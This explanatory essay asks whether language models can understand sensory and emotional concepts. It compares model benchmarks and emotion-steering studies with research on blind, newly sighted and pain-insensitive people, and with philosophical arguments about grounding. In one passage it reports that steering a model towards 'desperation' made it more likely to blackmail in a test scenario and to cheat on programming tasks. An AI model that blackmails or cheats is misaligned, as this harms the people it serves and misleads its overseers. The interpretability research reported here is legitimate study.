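For each quality, Xu and colleagues checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with each other. The table gives the number of comparisons in which they found no such shortfall:

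| Type of quality | GPT-4 | The other three models together |
|---|---|---|
| General | 7 of 7 | 9 of 21 |
| Senses | 4 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| Actions | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

The contrast may be greater than it appears in the table. The researchers could compare 22,730 pairs of people for each general quality, but only 105 for each sense and 196 for each type of action. A shortfall is easier to miss with so few pairs.

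They also tested whether words that were similar for people were also similar for the models. On this test, OpenAI's two models did only slightly worse on the senses than on general qualities, and much worse on actions. Google's two models did about equally badly on senses and actions, so the finding that models are weakest on actions does not hold for all four.

Xu and colleagues suggest that people seldom describe their movements in detail, or that knowledge of actions depends more on having a body. In either case, a text-only model would be at a greater disadvantage than a blind person, who has kicked balls and chewed food.

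Emotion ratings were among the models' best results. To check them, the researchers also compared the models with a second set of human ratings:

| Model | Pleasantness, first set | Pleasantness, second set | Arousal, first set | Arousal, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.78 | 0.44 | – | – |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

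These are rank correlations, where 1 means the model and the people put the words in the same order. Agreement on pleasantness is strong and mostly consistent, but agreement on arousal, meaning how exciting or calming a word is, is less reliable. This is partly because people's own arousal ratings in the two sets correlated at only about 0.6, but that does not explain Gemini's fall to 0.15. In any case, knowing that people find "funeral" unpleasant does not require feeling anything.

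Models' ratings may also understate what they have learned. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites evidence that training models on some of the human ratings can substantially improve their predictions of the rest. The models may already have had the knowledge but not expressed it in the form the task required, or they may have learned from the training how people tend to use the scale.

Conversely, a model may give correct information when asked but not use it otherwise. Newer and larger models come closer to human ratings, but they draw on sensory and bodily experience less like people do when they freely produce words associated with a concept. The blind participants who could name the colours of fruit but did not sort by colour showed a similar pattern.

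### Whether training on images brings models closer to people

GPT-4 came much closer to people's ratings than GPT-3.5 on qualities connected with sight. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that the correlation with people's ratings rose from 0.27 to 0.76 for how much people experience things by sight, and from 0.26 to 0.91 for how easily they can imagine them. It rose less for actions with the feet and legs, from 0.38 to 0.58.

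In the 2025 version, the more closely a quality was related to vision in people's ratings, the more GPT-4 tended to improve on GPT-3.5. This relationship accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement across the 18 qualities, and for 26% when Gemini was compared with PaLM. GPT-4 also did better than GPT-3.5 on touch, and Xu and colleagues suggest that what a model learns from images may spread to related senses.

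GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in much more than its exposure to images, and the companies have not published enough about their training to separate the causes. The pattern across qualities makes images a plausible cause, but a more capable model might also improve most where its predecessor was weakest, and GPT-3.5 was very weak on imageability. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a later text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4. They cite this as further evidence that models do poorly on sensory and motor qualities, but it also suggests that training on text alone can produce much of the improvement they attribute to images.

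A more direct comparison is between a language model and a version of the same model also trained on images. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison using 1,400 four-option multiple-choice questions in text. One question was which fruit has the roughest skin, and another was whether your elbows are above or below your hips when you stand with your hands behind your back.

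| Text-only model | Score | Score of the version with image training |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 38.3% | 41.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.0% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | 49.4% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2-72B | 62.3% | 63.9% |

All four improved, but by an average of only 2.3 percentage points. The gain was about 2.7 points on questions about vision and 1.4 on questions about the other senses. The added training also included text and practice at following instructions, which could account for some of the gain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best model overall, scoring 69%, compared with 86% for a group of seven graduate students.

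Yang and colleagues also tested whether a model's vector for a sensory word is closer to that of a synonym than to that of an antonym. Guessing would score 50%, and the models scored between about 50% and 72%. Versions trained on images did no better overall than their text-only counterparts, and the text-only BERT scored highest. But these scores may be a poor measure of what the models learned about the words. Many models placed "sugarless" closer to "sugary" than to "unsweetened", probably because the first two words look alike. The same models might still answer correctly if asked which drink contains sugar.

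### Which sensory questions models find hard

The models in Yang's test did better on questions about hearing, touch, taste and smell, senses they did not have, than on questions about vision. On the non-visual questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 91.6% and GPT-4o 91.0%, slightly above the students' 88.0%. On the vision questions, the students scored 85.2%, and the highest model score was 61.1%, from the text-only Qwen-Max.

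The questions themselves probably explain much of this. Someone who has never tasted anything could learn from books that corn is less bitter than coffee, but many of the visual questions required imagining a shape and then changing it. For example, one question was which way the opening of the lower half faces when the number 3 is cut in half horizontally. The correct answer is left, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the answer as up. The models were weakest on questions about symbols, body positions and folded or rotated shapes, and better on questions about colour.

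People born blind could answer many of these spatial questions by touch. A blind person can trace a raised 3 with a finger, or put her hands behind her back and notice where her elbows are. The models had to work out the answers from descriptions, so their difficulty does not show that a person needs sight to answer these questions. It may have as much to do with spatial reasoning as with the senses.

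Training on similar questions raised GPT-4o mini's score on a set of held-out questions from 58% to 79%. On those about the properties of colours, such as whether burgundy is more purplish or more bluish than red, its score rose from 57% to 100%, while the students scored 66%. Because the model did so much better than people on these questions, it has probably learned the question-writers' conventions as well as something about colour.

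These results come from models released in 2024 or earlier, and Xu's main results come from models released in 2023. Newer models have replaced all of them, so a score of 69% doesn't show what language models can do now. The comparison between matched models is more likely to remain useful, because it measures what image training adds rather than how well a particular model performs. But it covers only four pairs of open models, and the images they learned from were mostly still pictures with text, which seldom show what happens when someone folds a sheet of paper or turns it over.

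## What can be learned about emotions and pain without feeling them

A person can perceive a cube's shape directly by either touch or sight. She can feel her own fear directly, but she knows other people's fear only through signs such as their faces, voices, situations and words. Affective concepts, such as fear, pain and disgust, therefore have only one direct source, a person's own experience, and several sources that supply only signs of the state.

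It is risky to draw conclusions about emotions from newly sighted people. The Molyneux experiments used shapes. Naveh and colleagues did test late-sighted children on body language, but those children had had feelings all their lives and were learning to see the signs. Applying the shape results to someone who has the words for a feeling but has never had it requires assuming that feeling something is a channel like touch, and that people connect it with words and faces in the way they connect touch with sight. No sight-restoration study tests this assumption. One reason to doubt it is that newly sighted patients already know the shape from touch and only need to link it to sight, while someone who has only read about fear has no feeling to link.

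A closer emotional version of Molyneux's question would be whether a newly sighted adult could tell which of two faces looks frightened. She would know fear well and would probably have made a frightened face herself. *On the Role of Sensorimotor Experience in Facial Expression Perception* cites two studies which found that people blind from birth make spontaneous facial expressions. But she would have missed a lot of practice at reading expressions. *Embodied language of emotions* points out that sighted babies use other people's facial movements to guide their own actions before they can talk.

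### People who have never felt pain

People with congenital insensitivity to pain come closest to having the words for pain without the feeling. In this rare condition, the nerve fibres that carry pain signals do not work properly from birth. In *Is pain the price of empathy?*, Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006) compared 12 people who have the condition with a larger group who can feel pain. The patients did not wince or pull away from prolonged pinpricks, hard pinching, or contact with objects at 0 or 50 °C.

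The participants first read about painful situations, ranging from a mosquito bite to having a tooth drilled without a painkiller (Neurocritic, 2006, *Misery and Empathy*), and rated how much each would hurt another person. The patients' ratings did not differ from the other group's, and they judged pain from facial expressions about as well. Everyone then watched clips of accidents, such as a gymnast falling from a bar, in which the injured person's face was out of view and nobody cried out. The patients' ratings for these clips were significantly lower and more varied than the other group's, and they reacted with less distress.

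The patients had a good inferential understanding of pain and could recognise it in a face, but they had more trouble judging it from the injury alone. A plausible reason is that they could learn from conversation how much dental work and insect bites hurt, but not how much it hurts to land on your back from the particular height shown in a clip. If so, what the patients knew in words did not fully carry over to what they saw. However, the written situations and the clips covered different events, so comparing them can't measure a transfer gap.

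Nobody measured how much pain the people in the clips felt, so the study shows only that the patients disagreed with people who feel pain. It is still a fair guess that the patients underestimated the pain.

Patients who scored higher on a questionnaire about emotional empathy also gave higher pain ratings, for both faces and accidents. The other group showed no such relationship. Danziger and colleagues suggest that a patient who is good enough at sharing other people's feelings can make up for feeling no pain herself. The evidence is shaky with only 12 patients. Even a correlation of 0.7 in a group that size has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.9, and finding a correlation in one group but not in another does not show that the groups differ.

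### What their brains do when others are hurt

Parts of the brain that respond when a person is in pain, including the anterior insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex, also respond when that person sees someone else in pain. A popular explanation is that people understand others' pain by simulating it with their own pain circuits. If this explanation were complete, these regions should respond less, or not at all, to others' pain in people who have never felt pain themselves.

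Danziger and two other colleagues tested this in 2009 by scanning 13 patients and 13 healthy people while they looked at injuries to parts of the body and at faces in pain. The researchers had predicted that the patients would show less activity in these two regions, according to CORDIS's *Brain-imaging technique can be used to assess empathy*, but they found normal activity. Patients with higher empathy scores also had stronger responses in regions along the brain's midline, which people use when they imagine someone else's point of view.

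Jarrett (2009), in *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain*, reports one difference in the two groups' physical responses. The healthy participants became more physically aroused when the insula and mid-cingulate cortex were more active, but the patients did not. Danziger's team thinks these regions may register how distressing a scene is, regardless of the kind of distress. The patients have experienced grief and rejection, and may have drawn on those.

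The comparison with a language model is limited in an important way, because the patients lacked one kind of suffering but experienced others. They had also spent years among people who got hurt, said so and grimaced, which gave them plenty of chances to learn which signs go with the word "pain". The two studies probably share patients, because the condition is so rare and the same researcher led both.

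*Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* offers other possible explanations for the scans. The two regions may respond to anything striking, or the patients' brains may have developed differently. The paper also found that when hypnosis dulled ordinary people's own pain processing, their response to other people's pain fell too, which suggests that they respond to others' pain partly by using the same processing.

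Scans of two people who cannot feel pain and four who can give some support to the idea that these regions respond to anything striking. Stimuli strong enough to hurt activated much the same regions in both groups. But the neuroscientist Tor Wager objected, in Scientific American's *The Battle over Pain in the Brain*, that the researchers had not isolated the activity related to pain in the people who felt it, so they could not say how much the groups differed. He thinks pain may have its own pattern of activity within regions that also do other things. If he is right, a finding of "normal activity in the insula" could miss a real difference in Danziger's patients too.

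### Losing the words

Researchers can also study people who have feelings but are losing the concepts for them. In semantic dementia, the front of the temporal lobes wastes away and patients lose their knowledge of what words and things mean. *Putting Emotional Memories in Context* describes a theory that people use concepts to construct specific emotions. The theory predicts that these patients will have trouble telling one emotion from another, and the paper cites several studies in which they did.

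Many tests of emotion recognition also test vocabulary. A patient who has to choose between "disgust" and "anger" for a photograph of a face will do badly if she has lost the words, even if she understands the expression as well as she ever did. In *One Size Does Not Fit All*, Miller, Hsieh and colleagues (2011) gave three face tests to 12 people with semantic dementia, 17 with another dementia that mainly changes behaviour, 20 with Alzheimer's disease and 36 healthy people. All three patient groups were about equally impaired. After adjusting for language and perceptual problems, the researchers concluded that different deficits caused the similar scores.

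A simple language account also has difficulty explaining why damage to the right side of the brain can impair emotion recognition more than damage to the left. The left temporal lobe usually matters more for words, so on that account damage there should do more harm. *A tale of two hemispheres* compared 10 patients whose damage was mainly on the right with 12 whose damage was mainly on the left. The right-sided group was worse at recognising happy and angry faces, and for anger the difference remained after the researchers allowed for general problems with faces and with meaning. When the patients watched videos, which gave them more context, the two groups did equally well.

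Language may well help people sort feelings into kinds, but these studies don't show that language alone is enough, because every patient had a lifetime of experience with emotions.

### Finding an emotion inside a language model

Language models' pleasantness ratings for words agree closely with people's. Several groups have since looked inside the models for what corresponds to an emotion. Most look for a direction, which is a particular way the model's internal vectors shift when the input involves, say, fear.

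Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, give a typical recipe:

1. Run the model on many stories about fear, and do the same for anger, disgust, happiness, sadness and surprise. Record the vectors about two-thirds of the way up the stack of layers.
2. Average the vectors for each emotion, then subtract the average of all six, which leaves what is distinctive about each one.
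3. Remove the main directions in which the vectors vary for neutral material, since those have nothing to do with emotion.
4. Scale the result to a length of 1.

In an invented example with two-number vectors, fear stories average (3, 5) and all six emotions together average (2, 1), so the difference is (1, 4). If neutral stories vary mainly in the first number, step 3 sets that number to zero, which leaves (0, 4). Scaling then gives the fear direction, (0, 1).

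Researchers test what the direction does by adding some of it to the model's vectors while the model is working, which they call steering. Anthropic's interpretability team steered Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, in *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). Adding the desperation direction made Claude more likely to use blackmail in a test scenario and to cheat on programming tasks, while adding the calm direction made it less likely to do either. So these directions affect what the model does, as well as labeling emotional text.

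The directions are lists of numbers, so InfoQ's *Anthropic Paper Examines Behavioral Impact of Emotion-Like Mechanisms in LLMs* (2026) is misleading when it calls them "brain activity patterns". Sofroniew and colleagues more carefully use the term "functional emotions" for behaviour modelled on that of a person who has an emotion, and say that it does not imply any subjective experience. In Luo Lab's *How emotions affect LLMs*, Stanford neuroscientists call it debatable whether the way a language model processes emotion can teach us about biological brains.

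Earlier work had steered emotions in text. Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, shifted models' internal states towards a chosen emotion in several languages. The method was weakest in Hindi, where the shift still averaged roughly 50% across models, compared with more than 80% for German theatre texts. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) built its steering directions with a sparse autoencoder and applied them at increasing strength. The experiment could not establish the title's claim, because it tested whether steering would make a model's writing fit the emotion, and a good novelist can write text that fits an emotion they don't have at the time.

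### From stories to faces

Xing and colleagues tested whether a direction found in text also works on pictures, using three open vision-language models of about 8 billion parameters each (Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Ministral 3). They took directions from stories, two collections of photographed faces, computer-generated portraits, and generated scenes meant to evoke an emotion.

At first sight the text and picture directions have little in common. The cosine between the two for the same emotion was only 0.15 to 0.31. Yet they did nearly the same thing. While a model looked at a photograph of a face, the researchers changed its vector at every image position:

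new vector = old vector + 0.5 × (average vector length) × (emotion direction)

In Qwen3-VL, a direction taken from photographs raised the log-probability of its emotion by 4.96, which multiplies the probability by about 140. The emotion must usually have been a very unlikely answer beforehand, since a probability can't go above 1. The other five emotions became less likely, and random directions had almost no effect. Directions taken from stories had similar effects in all three models, so a direction from stories about fear could make a model label a face as fearful.

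Like the earlier steering results, this is stronger evidence for a shared concept than similar structure alone. But adding a vector half as long as a typical one is a large change, and may not resemble what happens when the model processes a face without it. The directions may also work mainly by promoting words for the emotion, since decoding them into text produces such words.

Xing and colleagues partly answer both. Removing all six directions made the models much worse at recognising emotions than removing the same number of random ones, so the models do normally use them. Steering also affected more than the name of the emotion. Steering towards anger or fear made Qwen3-VL more likely to judge a picture dangerous, and steering towards happiness made it more likely to judge it safe. In one collection of photographs, steering changed the model's answer about emotion for 47% of them and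 its answer about gender for only 2%. However, I don't see how these tests could rule out verbal associations, in which "angry" leads to "dangerous" with little information from the face.

When steered towards anger, Qwen3-VL also described facial details that fit anger, so its explanation of why a face looks angry is weak evidence of what information it got from the picture.

Nor is this immediate transfer, since all three models had trained on captioned pictures, many of them presumably of people smiling or crying.

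Xing and colleagues found that how the models arranged the six emotions relative to each other varied more between sets of examples than between models. They compared arrangements using a score on which 1 means identical. Different models given the same material had a median score of 0.95, while the same model given different material had a median of 0.66. With RAF-DB, a collection of photographed faces, disgust was closer to happiness and fear was closer to anger than with the other sources. A model's apparent concept of disgust therefore depends a good deal on which pictures of disgust the researchers use.

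In most sets, the main difference among the emotions matched how pleasant people find them. But only one of the six emotions, happiness, is clearly pleasant, so a model could produce most of this match by separating happiness from the rest. The match with people's ratings of how calming or exciting the emotions are was less reliable, as it was when models rated words.

Directions from one model also worked in another after conversion. Ministral 3's directions had essentially no effect when the researchers put them into Qwen3-VL unchanged. The researchers then used 3,000 general photographs, with no emotion labels, to fit a conversion between the two models. The converted directions raised the log-probability of the matching emotion by 3.33, about two-thirds as much as Qwen3-VL's own directions did. The two models evidently organise emotions in similar ways, which is less surprising given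 that much of their training data probably overlaps.

Xing and colleagues did not test voices, and Reichman and colleagues list speech as a topic for future work. A fair test would need the same sentence spoken in a cheerful voice and in a frightened one. Otherwise a model could identify the emotion from the words alone.

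## What the evidence implies for claims that language-trained systems understand

The studies of patients, blind people and models can support arguments both for and against the claim that language models understand. Sceptics can point to newly sighted patients who could not pick out by eye a shape they had felt, and conclude that a system that has only read about colour or pain also lacks something. Defenders can point to people blind from birth who reason well about colour, and conclude that language carries real knowledge. In both arguments, the meaning of "understand" changes partway through.

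### The sceptical argument

1. Newly sighted patients had concepts of shape from touch, yet at first could not recognise the same shapes by sight.
2. So learning through one channel does not supply what another channel gives.
3. Language models learned about the world through text.
4. So language models lack part of the concepts that people get from their senses and feelings.

The first premise fits the 2011 test if those patients could see the shapes properly. But the premise holds only for about the first two days, and the chicks needed no time.

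The second premise goes well beyond this evidence. The patients had the concept of a cube but could not yet recognise one by sight. That shows a gap between recognitional understanding in one sense and in another. It is not evidence about inferential understanding, which nobody tested. A lack of visual experience also cannot explain the failure, because the patients were looking at the objects at the time.

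The premise also generalises from a single pair of senses, touch and sight. Both present shapes directly, while text only describes them, so text may convey less than touch does. But text also contains facts about every sense, including some that nobody can learn by touch, such as that blood and ripe tomatoes are a similar colour.

The third premise was true of GPT-3, but most leading models now train on images as well.

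The conclusion is true in one sense, and the patients' results aren't needed to show it. A text-only model cannot pick out a red card because it cannot take in images. Such a model may also not know what red looks like, but the patients' failure is not evidence of that. It also doesn't follow that a text-only model will reason badly about colour or pain. Researchers have to test that directly, and when they did, models did well on questions about taste and badly on questions about folded shapes.

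### The favourable argument

1. People blind from birth gain real knowledge of colour, largely from language.
2. Models trained on text recover much of the same structure.
3. So these models have real knowledge of colour too.

The evidence for the first premise is good if "knowledge" means inferential understanding. Blind adults reason well about colour, though they know much less about the colours of particular animals. Language is also not their only source of knowledge.

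For the second premise, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes experiments by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, who showed GPT-3 some colour names with their RGB codes, the three numbers that set how much red, green and blue a screen mixes. GPT-3 then did well at giving codes for other colour names. It also learned directions such as "left" and "north" in small worlds made of typed characters, even when the researchers rotated those worlds. The rotated worlds are better evidence than the colour results, because many web pages list colour names beside their codes and GPT-3 could have memorised some.

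Getting from the second premise to the conclusion takes a further assumption, that any system with the right structure has the knowledge. Coelho Mollo and Millière reject it, because structures that match are too easy to find. Suppose that red, orange, yellow, green, blue and purple were evenly spaced around a circle, with similar colours side by side. Moving every name one place round would leave all the similarities as they were. There are 6 ways to turn the circle and each can also be flipped, so

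6 × 2 = 12 arrangements fit the similarities equally well, and only one is correct.

Real colours are unevenly spaced, which rules out many wrong ways of matching colour words to colours. But something besides this structure is still needed for "red" to refer to red.

The phrase "real knowledge" also changes meaning during the argument. In the first premise, blind people are credited with it because they can reason about colour. A reader may take the conclusion to mean that a model would recognise red on sight, or that it knows how red looks, but the blind participants had neither ability. If the argument is only about inferential understanding, it is a reasonable argument by analogy, and its strength depends on how much a model resembles a person.

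### How much a patient resembles a model

| | Newly sighted patient | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Senses and body before the test | Touch, hearing, taste, smell, feelings and years of moving about | None if trained only on text |
| Paired experience | Hours or days of seeing and handling the same things | None for a text-only model, up to billions of captioned images for others |
| Speed of learning | Can improve within a week without training | Often needs thousands of examples |
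| Change between tests | The brain keeps learning | Weights stay fixed unless someone trains the model |
| Correct response | Choosing one of two objects | Usually words, sometimes a drawing |

Fixed weights let researchers ask a model a thousand questions and start afresh each time, whereas a patient has gained experience by the second trial. Patients' and models' scores are also hard to compare because the response formats differ, and guessing succeeds far more often in a choice between two objects than on an open question.

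Paired experience may matter less for some tasks than the table suggests. In Xu and colleagues' study of crows and parrots, the models were not significantly better at recognising birds as birds with an image encoder trained on captions than with one trained on images alone (p = 0.45).

Green doubts that newly sighted people represent shapes as other people do, so he doubts that their results apply to everyone else. Applying those results to models would require a much bolder version of the Match Principle, namely that what a model computes from text and from images is related in the same way as what a patient perceives by touch and by sight. At a minimum, the model would have to represent the same property, such as shape, from both text and images, and the two representations would have to be about as hard to convert into each other as the patient's are.

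There is little reason to expect this. Even touch differs between groups of people. Green's *Newly Sighted Perceivers and the Relation Between Sight and Touch* cites findings that people blind from birth are worse than sighted people at judging an object's orientation by touch, but better at judging its size. Vision apparently helps calibrate touch for orientation. Models also differ, as LLaVA and Gemma 3 did in recalling facts from pictures. A result from one small open model may therefore not hold for another model, let alone for a person.

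### Whether words need a connection to the world

An older sceptical argument, which does not rely on patients, comes from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. In 1990 he asked whether anyone could learn Chinese from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, in which every entry leads to more characters. He called this the symbol grounding problem: how can a system's symbols mean something in themselves, and not only to the people who read them? He answered that the symbols must connect to what the senses take in. In *Language Writ Large* (Harnad, 2024), he admits to being surprised by how much ChatGPT can do, and suggests that regularities in language itself that appear only at very large scale may help to explain it. But he still thinks ChatGPT lacks "direct sensorimotor grounding" to connect its words to the things they stand for.

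The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller make a related argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them. They argue that a system trained only on form, such as written marks or speech sounds, is given the expressions but has no way to learn what speakers intend by them.

Bender and Koller imagine a very clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It learns to predict their messages, then cuts the cable and takes one person's place. It can manage small talk, but when the other person sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it can only reply with something like "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon from sticks, it cannot help. GPT-2, a 2019 model, replied "You're not going to get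 away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the same emergency.

This prediction about performance has held up poorly. Coelho Mollo and Millière pointed out in 2023 that language models often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. The argument about meaning does not depend on the prediction, but it has a gap. Bender and Koller say that the octopus could not pick out a coconut from a set of objects, and they conclude that it has learned no meaning at all. The octopus lacks recognitional understanding, much like Molyneux's man, but a newly sighted patient who cannot pick out a cube by eye still knows what "cube" means. She can find one by touch, while the octopus has no other sense it could use to recognise a coconut. So the disagreement is over whether a word can have meaning for a system that cannot recognise its object in any way.

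Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, think a model can learn meaning from text because a concept's meaning comes mainly from its role among other concepts. People know what a postage stamp is, even though no physical feature defines one. A stamp could be made of glass, or exist only online. It is a stamp because someone pays for it so that a letter will be delivered, and a model can learn these connections from text. Piantadosi and Hill also think text contains good evidence of such roles because human concepts produced the text, just as the moon's movements are evidence about gravity because gravity produces them.

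Piantadosi and Hill treat reference, the link between a word and a thing, as one part of a concept's role, which matters for some concepts and not for others. The octopus doesn't know what coconuts look like, but "water" meant something to people before they knew that water is H₂O. On this view, new senses would enrich a model's concepts, as chemistry enriched people's concept of water. This account works well for "postage stamp" but is less convincing for "red", because most of what people first learn about red is how to recognise it.

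Coelho Mollo and Millière object that relations among concepts cannot be enough, because indefinitely many networks of concepts are consistent and only some describe our world. They distinguish five things that people call grounding, and argue that only one, referential grounding, connects a representation to the world itself. Linking a word to an image inside the same system, for example, leaves open what makes the image about anything. They propose two conditions for referential grounding:

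1. The internal state carries information about something in the world.
2. Learning or selection has given the state the job of carrying that information.

They think a text-only model can meet the first condition indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because what they have heard or read traces back to people who have. A model's training text has the same kind of history. They think the model can meet the second condition through later training, in which people rate its answers partly for truthfulness. This training favours internal states that help the model give true answers, and what is true depends on the world.

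Coelho Mollo and Millière use a thought experiment to support their claim that senses are not what matters for reference. In it, implants record everything that millions of people see, hear and do, and a model learns to predict the recordings. The model has far richer data than any text-only model, but it too learns only from records of other people's contact with the world. They conclude that images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. They add that reference does not amount to understanding.

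*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models get round the grounding problem without solving it, because the people who wrote the text had already connected their words to the world, and a model can only weaken that connection by making things up. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is the kind that matters but argues that the problem remains unsolved. By contrast, *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) suggests that grounding may require only the right patterns of co-occurrence, caused by the world in the right way.

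Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that models understand. When they summarised their paper on a philosophy blog in 2026, one reader objected that a thermometer tracks temperature without understanding it, which does not contradict their claim. Another reader asked how a model differs from the simple controllers that engineers tune to keep a machine at a set level. This question is harder to answer. Engineers choose a controller's settings because they make it respond correctly to the world, so it also seems to meet both conditions for referential grounding. If it does, referential grounding is real but even simple devices can have it, and showing that a model has it settles little about what the model understands.

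There is also some evidence from inside models. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, traced how models use information about the surroundings to predict words. The link between surroundings and words formed mainly in the middle layers, where attention gathers the relevant information, and the same happened in dialogues that included images. The result shows that a model can learn to tie a word to the situation in its input without explicit training in grounding, but a critic like Harnad can reply that the input is still only data.

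Before most of this work appeared, about half of the language-processing researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense (cited in *Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026).

### Whether thinking needs senses

Some psychologists think concepts are made partly of perception and action. In Lawrence Barsalou's 1999 account, a person's concept of football draws on stored traces of kicking, the look of a pitch and the sound of a ball being struck. If all concepts are like this, a system without senses would have no concepts of the human kind.

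In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2024) disputes that all concepts are sensory. He accepts that "red" is partly sensory but thinks that "two" is not, and he reads the evidence from psychology as supporting a mixture of both kinds. He notes that even Barsalou allows that AI systems might have amodal concepts.

Chalmers then imagines a "pure thinker" that has never sensed anything and has no mental imagery. It seems conceivable that such a being could judge that one plus one is two, and even prove that there are infinitely many primes. Chalmers holds that what is conceivable is possible unless something rules it out. Thought might turn out to have a hidden nature that ties it to sensing, as water turned out to be H₂O, but he finds no good candidate for such a nature. He calls his argument brief and inconclusive, and someone who already shares Barsalou's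 view may doubt that the being is thinking.

If the pure thinker can also read and write, it can think about Barack Obama or water, because other people's words connect it to these things. It still could not fully grasp "red", "loud" or "painful". It would know how these concepts relate to others and depend on other people for the rest. Chalmers therefore comes close to the sceptic's fourth step without using evidence from the patients. He treats the missing part as a limit on a system's grasp of certain concepts, not as a reason to deny that it thinks. He does not argue that language models do think.

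People who have never felt pain still judge written descriptions of it much as others do, so it may be possible to understand a lot about an experience without having had it. But these people can draw on their bodies and other kinds of distress, which Chalmers's pure thinker lacks.

### Mary and knowing what red is like

Frank Jackson proposed the standard thought experiment about experiential understanding in 1982. Mary is a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour vision. She then leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson argued that she learns what it is like to see red, so the physical facts cannot be all the facts. He later changed his mind, as The Philosophers' Magazine's *Frank Jackson, Latter Day Physicalist* indicates. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* lists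 nine disputed assumptions behind the argument, including that what Mary gains is information.

David Lewis denied that assumption in *What Experience Teaches* (1988). He held that knowing what an experience is like is an ability to remember, imagine and recognise it. On this view, Mary gains this ability when she sees the tomato, but she learns no new fact. *Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten*, which opposes this reply, also credits it to the philosopher Laurence Nemirow.

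The 2011 patients help to show what Lewis's ability includes and excludes. They could usually match a seen shape to the same shape seen again, so they could already recognise how it looked, but they could not tell that it was the shape they had just felt. Mary might be in the same position if someone handed her unlabelled coloured cards. She could learn how each one looks and recognise it the next day, and still have to work out which is red.

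The ability reply supports the case for AI models that handle images less than it may seem to, because Lewis was writing about recognising and imagining an experience. These models can sort red pictures from green ones and draw red things on request. Sorting pictures shows that a model can recognise a colour, which a cheap sensor can also do, but not that it has an experience to recognise.

*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) uses the Mary thought experiment to argue against the idea that computation could produce experience. Before she leaves the room, Mary has a complete description of the computations involved in seeing red, but she still does not have the experience. This does not show that carrying out the computations would fail to produce it, because Mary's own visual system does not carry them out, whereas a computer running them would. Mary is more like a text-only model, which is trained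 on descriptions of colour vision but does not carry out anything like it.

Lee and Lim (2024), in *Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language*, tried to test for a Mary-like gap. They gave models 50 examples of phrases sorted into two groups by a feature such as rhyme, a capital letter or final punctuation, and asked them to sort new ones. Six text-only models averaged between 45% and 60%, where guessing gives 50%. But a model can detect a repeated word or a full stop from the text alone, without sight or hearing, so the models may have failed to spot the rule. GPT-4o did much better, and Lee and Lim could not explain why by comparing open models with and without image training.

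### Models that also have images, sound or a body

The sceptic's third premise is false for a model trained on images and sound. Whether such a model has senses depends on what counts as a sense. Chalmers distinguishes receiving input from the world, representing it in a picture-like form, and having sensory experience. Image and audio files provide input, but they are usually stored as digits, so they don't clearly provide picture-like representation. Nobody knows whether models have sensory experience. If they do, Chalmers thinks they might fully grasp "red".

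Researchers can now test recognitional understanding directly by showing a model a picture and asking about it. Many models do well. But some models that handle both words and pictures fail to carry information from one to the other, as GPT-5 did with film posters and SenseNova-U1 with jersey numbers. These models resemble the newly sighted patients more closely than a text-only model does, because they have both channels but fail to connect them. A good answer in words is therefore weak evidence of what a model can do with pictures, and vice versa.

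Input channels beyond text, such as images, seem to add little to what models can do in text alone, as Yang's study of matched open models suggested. Chalmers notes that OpenAI tested GPT-4 with and without image input on exams such as those for law students. The scores were usually about the same, though both versions may have been trained on images.

Robots come closer to what Harnad asked for. In their 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, models that learn from images, language, the robot's sense of its own position and records of its movements. Some of the models' internal states persist through training because they help the robot act successfully. Coelho Mollo and Millière also say that what any of these systems represent may not match human concepts at all. A robot could then handle cubes expertly while classifying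 shapes in a way that no person would recognise.

A body of this kind would help less with affective concepts such as pain. A robot could use a camera to recognise a wince, as people who have never felt pain can, and a heat sensor to pull its arm away from a hot surface, but neither ability would show that it felt pain.
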